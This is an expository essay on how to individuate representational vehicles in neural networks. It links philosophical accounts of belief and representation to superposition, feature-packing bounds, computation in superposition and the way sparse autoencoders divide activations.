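# Superposition and the individuation of representational vehicles in neural networks

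## Vehicles, contents and the counting of mental states

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something else, such as an object, a property or a state of affairs. Philosophers distinguish the representational vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that carries the meaning, from the content, which is what the state means. Many also hold that beliefs are representations, so that a person who believes that London is north of Paris has an internal state with that content. This view raises the question of how to individuate vehicles, which means deciding whether there is one vehicle or two, and whether the same vehicle has occurred again. Individuating vehicles is much harder in artificial neural networks, such as those behind ChatGPT, than in printed sentences, because a network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and researchers can divide one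 list into meaningful parts in more than one way.

### Vehicles and contents

On a road map, a thin blue line is a vehicle and the river it stands for is the content. The line has properties the river lacks, such as being ten centimetres long and made of ink. A printer could redraw it in green at twice the size and it would still represent the same river. A reader could count the lines on the map without knowing anything about the country. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, uses maps to explain this distinction to people who study AI systems, and gives the brain as a harder case. Candidate vehicles in the brain include the firing rates of particular neurons and patterns of activity across a whole population of neurons.

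Only the vehicle of a representation has causal effects. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates this with a machine that adds. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into numerals, and a second assigns numbers to the numerals. The states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the machine to go into the state that stands for 5, but the number 5 itself plays no causal role. The mapping from physical states to numerals is already a rule for individuating vehicles, since two slightly different voltages may both count as the numeral 3, while a larger difference makes a different numeral. An engineer chose that rule for a pocket calculator, but nobody chose one for a trained neural network, so anyone who wants to say what the network's vehicles are has to find a rule or impose one.

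Vehicles and contents need not match one to one. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express one proposition. On a map, one symbol can help represent several facts. Moving a mountain symbol north also changes what the map shows about the distance to the coast and the direction of the walk to the oasis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, although the map has no separate symbol for either fact.

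### Beliefs as internal states

Representationalism about belief is the view that, in the central cases, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right part in reasoning and action. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, then recalls it during a video about molluscs and mentions it to Kai's daughter. The belief is standing while the representation is stored in memory and becomes occurrent when Kai retrieves it for use. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls representationalism probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy, but favours a rival.

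Jerry Fodor gave the view its most exact form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out. Slightly rewritten, it is this:

X believes that p ⇔ for some internal representation S, X stands in relation B to S, and S means that p.

Whether a system bears the relation B to S depends on S's functional role. S must be available for inference, combine with desires to produce action, and so on. Philosophers often picture this as S lying in a "belief box". S is a type, which can occur repeatedly, and each occurrence is a token, just as the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter *a*. Discrete tokening is the occurrence of a separate, identifiable state for each content that the system represents. Fodor's theory relies on discrete tokening in two places. The words "for some S" presuppose that there is a fact about whether such a state is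 present. His account of complex thoughts presupposes that a state can recur as part of another, since a token of the thought that P and Q must contain a token of the same type that occurs when someone thinks P alone.

Hardly anyone thinks that each of a person's beliefs has its own token representation. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Most people believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before anyone raised the matter. Representationalists usually reply that such beliefs are implicit, meaning that the person hasn't stored them but can quickly derive them from something stored. Fodor restricted his formula to attitudes that do causal work in an actual train of thought, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". But quickness comes in degrees, so no sharp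 line separates what a person implicitly believes from what the person could merely work out. Only explicit beliefs have a sharp boundary, because a token representation is either stored or not.

Several vehicles may also share one content. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe models of memory in which a person keeps redundant copies of a single belief in separate fragments, each copy with its own network of associations. None of this refutes representationalism, which needs a definite set of vehicles, at least in the core cases, but not a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents.

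Some rival theories of belief do not require a representational vehicle. Dispositionalists identify believing that p with a pattern of dispositions, such as being ready to assent to p, to act on it, and to show surprise if it proves false. For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has a belief if attributing that belief helps to make sense of its behaviour. Dennett's example is a chess program that reliably brings its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents the instruction to do so. Dennett and Davidson also accept that two incompatible schemes of interpretation may fit a subject equally well, and that there may be no fact about which beliefs the subject has in such a case. A representationalist would normally look inside the subject to decide between the two schemes, but the internal states of a neural network may also fit incompatible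 interpretations equally well.

### Meaning and belief are further questions

How many vehicles a system has is a separate question from what each one means, and both are separate from whether the system believes those contents. Evidence about one of these questions is often mistaken for evidence about another.

The frog is the standard example of a dispute about content alone. Its visual system contains a state that triggers a snap of the tongue, and philosophers have variously taken that state to represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. They disagree about the state's content, but they all treat it as a single vehicle. In neuroscience, the uncertainty may instead be about the vehicle. Mace observes in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that even when a neuron responds to a bar at a particular angle, it can remain unclear whether the vehicle is the individual spike, the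 train of spikes, or the firing rate compared with baseline.

Belief requires more than a vehicle with a content, because a system can represent a proposition without believing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending to make it so. The proposition is the same, but the attitude differs.

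Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, consider how to test whether a language model represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. A researcher trains a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict "singular" or "plural" from the model's internal numbers. The researcher then removes that information from the numbers and checks whether the model starts to choose the wrong verb forms. Success at both steps shows that the information is present and that the model uses it. For a genuine representation, Millière and Buckner add, the state must also be capable of being wrong, which requires an account of what its function is to track. Even meeting all these conditions would not settle how many representational vehicles the model has, because the probe takes in the whole list of numbers and could succeed whether that list had ten meaningful parts or ten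 thousand. The experiment also does not establish that the model *believes* the subject to be plural.

Some research programmes need answers to more than one of these questions at once. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a system would take the algorithmic facts about an AI system, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list the AI system's current beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes. An interpretationist could treat the entries as useful attributions without making claims about their vehicles. But Chalmers also describes an extension, mechanism logging, which would link each entry to the internal mechanism responsible for it wherever possible. This extension makes sense only if there are identifiable mechanisms to link.

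### Activations, neurons, directions and features

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The model first splits the text into words or pieces of words, which engineers also call tokens, in a sense unrelated to Fodor's. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In every layer, an attention mechanism gives each position a weighted mix of information from other positions. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about the class to the vector for "it". A feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. The attention mechanism and the MLP both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.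 Given "To be or not to", it might assign the highest probability to "be".

An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A neuron is one hidden unit of the network. In a transformer, the word usually refers to a unit of the feed-forward block. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

Each unit in a layer supplies one axis of a space, and an activation is a point in that space, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A layer with a thousand units therefore has a thousand-dimensional space. Words with similar meanings tend to be near one another, so "country", "town" and "city" might form one cluster and "income", "payment" and "costs" another. A direction is an arrow in the space. It may run along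 a single axis, and so correspond to one neuron, or diagonally across many. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman", and arrived close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is a direction, and no single unit has to correspond to it.

A feature, at a first pass, is a property that the network represents, and researchers often assume that each feature has a direction of its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation *h* as a weighted sum:

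*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *w*₁ is the direction of the first feature and *f*₁ is the feature's value on the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent. Two of their examples of features are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog".

Suppose that a layer has two units. If the French direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0, 1), each unit tracks one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A French text without a dog now produces the activation (0.71, 0.71), and an English text with a dog produces (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying the activation by the French direction entry by entry and adding the products still gives 1 for the French text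 and 0 for the English one. A feature can therefore be definite even if no neuron corresponds to it. Large networks probably have more features than dimensions. If so, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles and must overlap, which is called superposition.

The word "feature" obscures the distinction between vehicle and content because it is used for both. In his post on representation, Williams collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) treat features as parts of the network when they say that weights connect them, but elsewhere they describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are properties of a picture. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also call features "directions". Counting features can therefore mean counting contents or counting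 candidate vehicles, and the examples of the planets and the duplicate memories show how much the two counts can differ.

Some definitions of "feature" imply that a network has a definite number of features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors, and compare them to the cells of an organism. If such units exist, decomposing a network must eventually end at a definite number of them. The term "representation" can be just as ambiguous. Engineers apply it to almost any useful internal encoding, but Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that anyone who wants the stronger philosophical sense must, among other things, individuate the vehicles that bear the content.

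### Unknown numbers and missing numbers

A count can fail because nobody can find out the number, or because there is no number to find. The coins in a sealed jar have a definite number, and better instruments would help us find it even if nobody can open the jar. The hills in a rolling landscape may have no definite number, because the count depends on how deep a dip must be to separate two hills. Nothing in the landscape determines that depth, so better instruments would not help.

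Mace describes two sorts of problem in neuroscience, though they are not always easy to tell apart. Researchers may be unsure which of several candidates is the vehicle. The boundaries of a vehicle may also be blurred, so that it is unclear which neurons belong to the relevant population or how fast a cell must fire to count. In practice, researchers set these limits by convention or stipulation, or the resolution of their instruments sets them. Mace objects that there is no principled way to set them, but a better theory of representation might still supply one. Conflicting counts are therefore weak evidence that there is no correct count, since ignorance would also produce them.

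A count can depend on the choice of unit without causing any problem. A pack of cards is one pack, four suits or fifty-two cards, and each count is correct once the unit is specified. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar attitude to neural networks. They object to the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of the explanation's purpose, and point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. The comparison works well for nested levels, where the counts don't conflict because cells make up organs just as cards make up suits. It is less clear that it covers rival divisions of the same state at the same level.

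An activation in the layer with two units can be divided into parts in more than one way. A French text that mentions a dog produces the activation (0, 1.41). Along the French and dog directions, this activation has two parts, each with the value 1. But a researcher could add a direction for "French text about a dog" that points straight along the second axis, and the activation would then have a single part with the value 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, and the next layer receives the same two numbers either way. The choice would matter to Fodor, who holds that a complex thought must have its simpler constituents as parts.

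How later layers use the activation may settle a case like this. The description with two parts explains more if one later component responds to French whatever the topic and another responds to dogs in any language, while the description with one part explains more if everything downstream responds only to the combination. But several divisions might do equally well by every justifiable standard, reproducing the activations equally accurately, using equally few parts, and predicting the effects of interventions equally well. This has become a practical worry because sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into parts, find different numbers of parts depending on the experimenter's settings.

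It is unclear whether a network has a definite set of content-bearing states if its activations can be divided in several equally good ways. It may have one, of which the methods give competing descriptions. Or it may have one only relative to a chosen division. In that case, Fodor's "for some S" claim has no settled truth value until someone specifies the division, unless every acceptable division contains a state with the content in question.

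## How a network packs more features than it has dimensions

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions, but the features' directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readings for other features change too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks small enough to inspect completely and worked out when training favours superposition despite this interference.

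### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h*, then tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature, so *h* is a weighted sum of feature directions. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, which gives one reading per feature. The model then adds a constant *b*, the bias, to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero.

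Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which determines how heavily training penalises errors in reconstructing it.

In one experiment, the model had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

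Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and every active feature has the value 1, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
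| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the ReLU removes the negative interference by turning both readings of −0.81 into zero. The two readings of 0.31 remain. A negative bias can remove them, but it also lowers the reading for feature 1, so the directions must be longer to compensate. Elhage and colleagues found both adjustments in their trained models. For example, with a bias of −0.45 and directions 1.2 units long, feature 1 at full strength reads 1 and its neighbours read 0, but at half strength feature 1 reads only 0.28.

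The second row is a worse failure. Features 1 and 3 are active, yet the highest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the activation is the same as if feature 2 had occurred alone at 0.62 of full strength. Later layers receive the same two numbers in both cases, so no decoder could tell the cases apart. The experimenters know which features were present only because they supplied the list *x*, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

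### Sparsity, importance and correlation

Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of five independent features is active on 10% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 0.1% of inputs.

Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, where two features share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the activation is the first minus the second. A ReLU decoder decodes a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second, so it fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each feature is active with probability *p*, the expected squared error, summed over both features, is 2*p*². Storing one feature and always guessing that the other is absent gives an error of *p*. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.1 it cuts the error from 0.1 to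 0.02. The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are.

How a network represents a feature also depends on the feature's importance. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of two features and the relative importance of one of them. They found sharp boundaries between three results: the model did not represent that feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it a dimension of its own.

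Correlation can change how many directions a model uses to represent the same features. In another experiment, six features formed three pairs, and the members of a pair were always active together. When each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs, the model stored six directions, arranged as a hexagon. Above about 25%, it merged each pair into a single direction that tracked the two features jointly and discarded the difference between them, leaving three vehicles for six features.

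Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their model. Researchers still dispute how far trained language models rely on superposition. But the experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that the number of stored features depends on the statistics of the data as well as the width of the layer.

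### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, although researchers often treat the two as the same thing. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of the rotated French and dog directions.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an informal research note, describes four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. The trained neurons roughly implemented the identity *xy* = ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²], with each responding to the sum or the difference. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* separately would find that each neuron responds to both and call it polysemantic, but nothing is in superposition because there are four neurons for only two inputs. Accidents of training can also make neurons polysemantic. Lecomte and colleagues,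 whose work Shi and colleagues review, showed that random starting weights can put two features on one neuron, and that the usual pressure towards sparse activity can keep them there even when other neurons are free.

Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which can represent more features than it has dimensions even though it has no neurons to be polysemantic. The stream has no special axes, since an engineer could rotate it and compensate in the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the network's behavior. In a feed-forward block, having more features than neurons means that some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also do so when features don't outnumber them, so one cannot tell from a survey of polysemantic neurons how many features a network has, or even that it has more features than neurons.

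### How many directions fit

High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. A short calculation gives a lower bound on how many.

Pick *N* directions at random in *d* dimensions, and allow any two of them to overlap by at most *e*. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the typical overlap of two random directions as 1/√*d*, which is about 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. Larger overlaps quickly become unlikely. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than *e*, positively or negatively, is at most 2exp(−*de*²/2). There are fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the limit is less than *N*²exp(−*de*²/2). If this number is 1 or less, some choice of *N* directions has no such pair. Solving for *N* gives

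*N* ≈ exp(*de*²/4)

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto 2025) gives a width of 4,096 for Mistral 7B and LLaMA 7B, two small language models. At that width, there is room for at least 28,000 directions if any two may overlap by up to 0.1, meaning they meet at an angle between about 84 and 96 degrees. If they may overlap by up to 0.2, there is room for at least 6 × 10¹⁷.

For small overlaps the formula is useless. At 0.01 it guarantees about one direction, although the axes alone supply 4,096. An older result, the Welch bound, sets a limit from above: *N* directions in *d* dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least √((*N* − *d*)/(*d*(*N* − 1))). Combining the two results gives the following picture for a layer of width 4,096:

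| Largest overlap allowed | Number of directions that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 4,096 |
| 0.01 | between 4,096 and 6,936 |
| 0.1 | at least 28,000 |
| 0.2 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The figures in the last two rows are only lower bounds, and they depend on the method of proof. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that the constant in such bounds depends on how one constructs the directions. Replacing the 4 in the formula above with an 8 would reduce 28,000 to 167. Upper bounds exist for larger overlaps too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses one that also grows exponentially with *d*, but that bound contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no definite figure.

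The amount of overlap allowed affects how many directions fit in a layer much more than these details do. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 increases the number for the same layer from fewer than 7,000 to hundreds of quadrillions. Luisto uses 0.1 and 0.01 as examples but remarks that neither value has any special meaning.

### Interference among many active features

A limit on pairwise overlap does not by itself make the features readable, because several may be active at once. If directions have length 1, the reading for feature *i* is

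*f*ᵢ + (the sum of *f*ⱼ × overlap of *i* and *j*, over all other active features *j*)

Suppose that *k* features are active, each with the value 1. If the feature directions are random, their overlaps have a typical size of 1/√*d* and random signs, so they partly cancel. Their sum has a typical size of √(*k*/*d*), which is 0.125 for 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of interference in its analysis.

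Typical interference is small beside a signal of 1, but it can still produce many false readings when there are many features. If a later unit treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that a feature is present, an absent feature will look present only when the interference reaches four times its typical size, which happens about three times in 100,000. With 28,000 features in total, about one absent feature will look present on each input, and with a million, about thirty will. With 6 × 10¹⁷ features, there would be some twenty trillion false readings per input. The largest packing numbers are therefore a poor guide to how many features a network could use when dozens are active together.

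The estimate also assumes that overlaps cancel. In the worst case, 64 overlaps of 0.1 all have the same sign and add up to 6.4, which is much larger than the signal. If a limit on pairwise overlaps had to keep the total below 0.5 in every case, each overlap would have to be below about 0.008. By the Welch bound, at most 5,461 directions could fit in 4,096 dimensions under that limit.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved more generally that if one fixed linear map must read every feature accurately for every combination of *k* active features, the width has to grow roughly as *k*² log *N*. A nonlinear decoder can work with a width of order *k* log(*N*/*k*). Adding a bias and an activation function to each linear reading does not significantly reduce the required width. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility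 in feature superposition*, showed that a width of order *k* log *N* is enough for linear reading if it only has to succeed with high probability on each input. The two results on linear reading are consistent because the first requires success on every input. Success on most inputs seems the more realistic requirement for a language model, but the mathematics does not determine which requirement to use.

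Garg and colleagues also show that the angle between two feature directions doesn't determine whether the features interfere. The direction a network adds to store a feature when it is present can differ from the direction a later layer uses to read it. The stored directions for "cat" and "happy" might be far from perpendicular, and the network could still read both features perfectly if the reading direction for each were perpendicular to the stored direction of the other. Anyone who counts features by measuring angles needs to know which kind of direction they have measured.

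All these results concern capacity, the maximum number of features a layer can represent, and a layer may represent far fewer. The informal note on polysemanticity gives the example of a layer of width 10,000 that represents only ten of the ten million features in its environment. Even features that a researcher can read from a layer may not be used by the network. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a researcher can read off from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights whether any two given input features are both present. Such a layer is untrained, and there may be no later layer that uses the result. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept.

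### Whether the network sets its own tolerance

One could reply that the network's own weights and nonlinearities fix the tolerance, so researchers don't have to choose it. In the pentagon, training determined the bias, which determines how much interference the ReLU removes. A neuron in a trained transformer also has fixed weights, so whether a given amount of interference changes its output is a fact about the network.

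Trained networks may suppress small errors. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which found plateaus around the model's activations, regions where small changes to an activation barely changed the output. Hänni and colleagues treat this as weak evidence of an error-correcting mechanism. The informal note makes a related criticism of the toy model, whose training penalises any positive interference that reaches the output, however small. If real networks discard small interference, the toy model may misjudge how much superposition harms their performance.

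The need for further computation also rules out some very lenient standards. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be perfectly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides the activations with the feature from those without it, while no single feed-forward layer can make their conjunction separable. The gap between the activations with and without a feature can be too small for the next layer to use. They therefore require every reading to fall within a set distance *ε* of the correct value, 0 or 1, although they still have to choose the value of *ε*.

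The reply is right that a tolerance can be a fact about the network, but each neuron that reads from a layer has its own tolerance. Suppose that two neurons, one in a later layer than the other, both read from the same layer and detect French. The earlier neuron's bias cancels interference of up to 0.1, and the later neuron's cancels up to 0.3. Interference of 0.2 from an active dog feature then changes the earlier neuron's output but not the later one's. The network fixes both thresholds, but because they differ, the layer they read from has no single tolerance.

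A threshold also doesn't determine how much error is too much. Once the input to a ReLU is above zero, any further increase in interference changes the output a little. The number of acceptable directions would depend on whether a researcher counted only changes to the model's most probable next word or any shift in its probabilities. Shi and colleagues add that a later layer can use a feature without recovering its value to any particular accuracy. Even a tolerance taken from the network might therefore exclude features that its behaviour depends on.

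The choice of tolerance would matter less if the number of directions *in use* stayed the same over a wide range of tolerances. Flat plateaus would make that more likely. The packing bounds describe only how many directions could fit, so testing whether the number in use stays the same requires evidence about what later layers respond to.

### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to produce new features from the ones it has, which takes more room than storing features, so storage may be the wrong thing to measure.

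A layer that must detect every pair of features that occur together could give each pair its own neuron, with output ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A thousand features would then need almost half a million neurons. Hänni and colleagues found a design that needs far fewer, in which each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To check a particular pair, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both members. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active.

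This design needs a width of about √*M*, ignoring logarithmic factors, when its *M* input features are themselves in superposition. Those factors can be enormous. For inputs that are not in superposition, the width grows as the eighth power of log *M*, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features. The result describes how the required width grows with *M*, but it can't be used to estimate the width needed in networks of ordinary size.

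Errors also build up when one computation feeds another. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce the error in the readings after each step. They argue that a deep network of width *d* can then simulate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5, as long as few of the circuit's features are active at once.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. If a fixed network design can compute any ordered list of *N* pairwise conjunctions, given the right weights, those weights must contain at least about *N* log *N* bits, because there are at least *N*! possible lists. A layer that connects *d* units to *d* others has *d*² weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are both fixed, *N* can be at most of the order of *d*²/log *d*. For *d* = 4,096 this is about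 two million, ignoring constant factors, though the same layer could hold at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps of up to 0.2.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this network's near-quadratic capacity with the *d*^1.5 of Hänni and colleagues. It attributes the higher capacity to thresholding after each stage, which turns approximate readings back into exact ones.

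These results lower the ceiling from exponential to roughly quadratic, which helps rule out absurdly large counts, but they don't determine the actual count. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any member of a large family of functions, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons. For example, the design that detects all pairs computes a single fixed list of outputs, and for large *M* it needs fewer neurons than their formula would require for a family with that many outputs. A trained network also computes one particular function, so the formula does not limit how many features it computes.

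The width a layer needs also depends on how much error is tolerated. Li and colleagues calculated exactly how wide a single layer of threshold units must be to compute all pairwise conjunctions. They used two standards of success, requiring either that the expected number of wrong outputs approach zero or that the probability of every output being correct approach one. The first is harder to meet, because a rare input can cause a great many errors at once. The width also depends on whether the units' thresholds are set at a simple midpoint or at their best values. When the active features are a tiny enough fraction of the total, the four combinations of standard and threshold require widths of 16, 8, 4 and 2 times *k* log *N*, an eightfold range for the same features and task.

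Experiments on a very small network show that it can be hard to count the functions a network computes, even when researchers specify the task themselves. Braun and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

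*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) returned to the task without the mixing. The network handled half the inputs and dropped the others when it was trained to minimise squared error. When it was trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more severely, it handled all 100. According to Shi and colleagues, the network then used five to seven neurons for each input, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers copied the activity pattern for one input onto the neurons for another, the strongest output moved to the second input in every pair they tested, which is good evidence that the network used these patterns. However, its outputs rose only about 0.81 times as fast as they should have, so whether it computed 100 functions or only approximated them depends on how much error one accepts.

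## How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation, and when the division is unique

For a language model, researchers have only the activations, so they must infer from each one a short list of directions that could have produced it. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

### Encoder, sparsifying step and decoder

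Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a small transformer whose feed-forward block had 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed direction *d* in activation space and a value *f* that changes with the input. For an activation *x*, the SAE computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

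*x′* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a baseline *b* from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix *W* to get one reading per latent, adds a bias *c* to each reading, and applies the ReLU. The resulting list of values is the activation's code, and a latent is active if its value is not zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results.

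Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise a loss:

(squared length of *x* − *x′*) + 2*λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The second term is the L1 penalty, which favors having few active latents, and *λ* sets its weight. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every value. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. Its encoder keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the others to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active latents in advance.

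Finding the sparsest code is a hard search problem, and this encoder only approximates the solution. Bricken and colleagues accepted this approximation partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network could not access. Their loss also does not depend on how later layers use the activation, so they could use those later effects as a separate check.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

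The difference between *x* and *x′* is reconstruction error, and the L1 penalty makes some of it unavoidable. If an activation points along one latent's direction and has length *L*, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is *L* − *λ*, so the reconstruction is too short by *λ*. If an activation is within *λ* of the baseline, no latents are active.

Whole features can also end up in the error. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that an optimal dictionary can leave a feature there if the feature varies widely while each latent is inactive, but not if it occurs only when some latent is active. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador". The loss is then lowest if the dog latent's direction tilts towards the labrador direction, even if the network stores the two features at right angles. The latent's direction would therefore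 differ from the direction the network uses for dogs.

The reconstruction error is often large. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, after scaling its activations to length 1. The mean squared error was 0.166, about a sixth of the squared length. The number of active latents is therefore the number of parts in the reconstruction, and the activation may have parts that the reconstruction leaves out.

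### One red square, one part or two

An activation may be perfectly reconstructed from different numbers of parts, as with the French text about a dog, but an SAE's loss can be lower for one division than for another. Suppose a layer stores red as the direction (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), with a baseline of zero. A red square produces the activation (1, 1), which has length 1.41. One dictionary has latents for attributes, and another has latents for conjunctions, including a "red square" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71).

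| Dictionary | Active latents | Values | Reconstruction | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | "red" and "square" | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Conjunctions | "red square" | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, so the state contains two vehicles according to the first dictionary and one according to the second.

The L1 penalty favours the conjunction. If *λ* is 0.1, the best attribute code has two values of 0.9 and a total loss of 0.38, while the best conjunction code has one value of 1.31 and a loss of 0.27. This is because a straight line to a point is shorter than a route with a corner. Dorrell generalises this to any activation that uses two latents with different directions. A single latent pointing at the activation would reconstruct it equally well with a smaller penalty. If the dictionary is large enough, the loss can therefore reach its minimum with only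 one active latent for each activation. In that solution, activations share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the baseline.

In practice, dictionary size limits this. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 attribute latents but 100 conjunction latents, so a dictionary of 20 conjunction latents would cover only a fifth of the combinations. Variation in strength also favours attributes. A pale red square might produce (0.5, 1), which the attribute latents reconstruct exactly, while the "red square" latent can get no closer than (0.75, 0.75).

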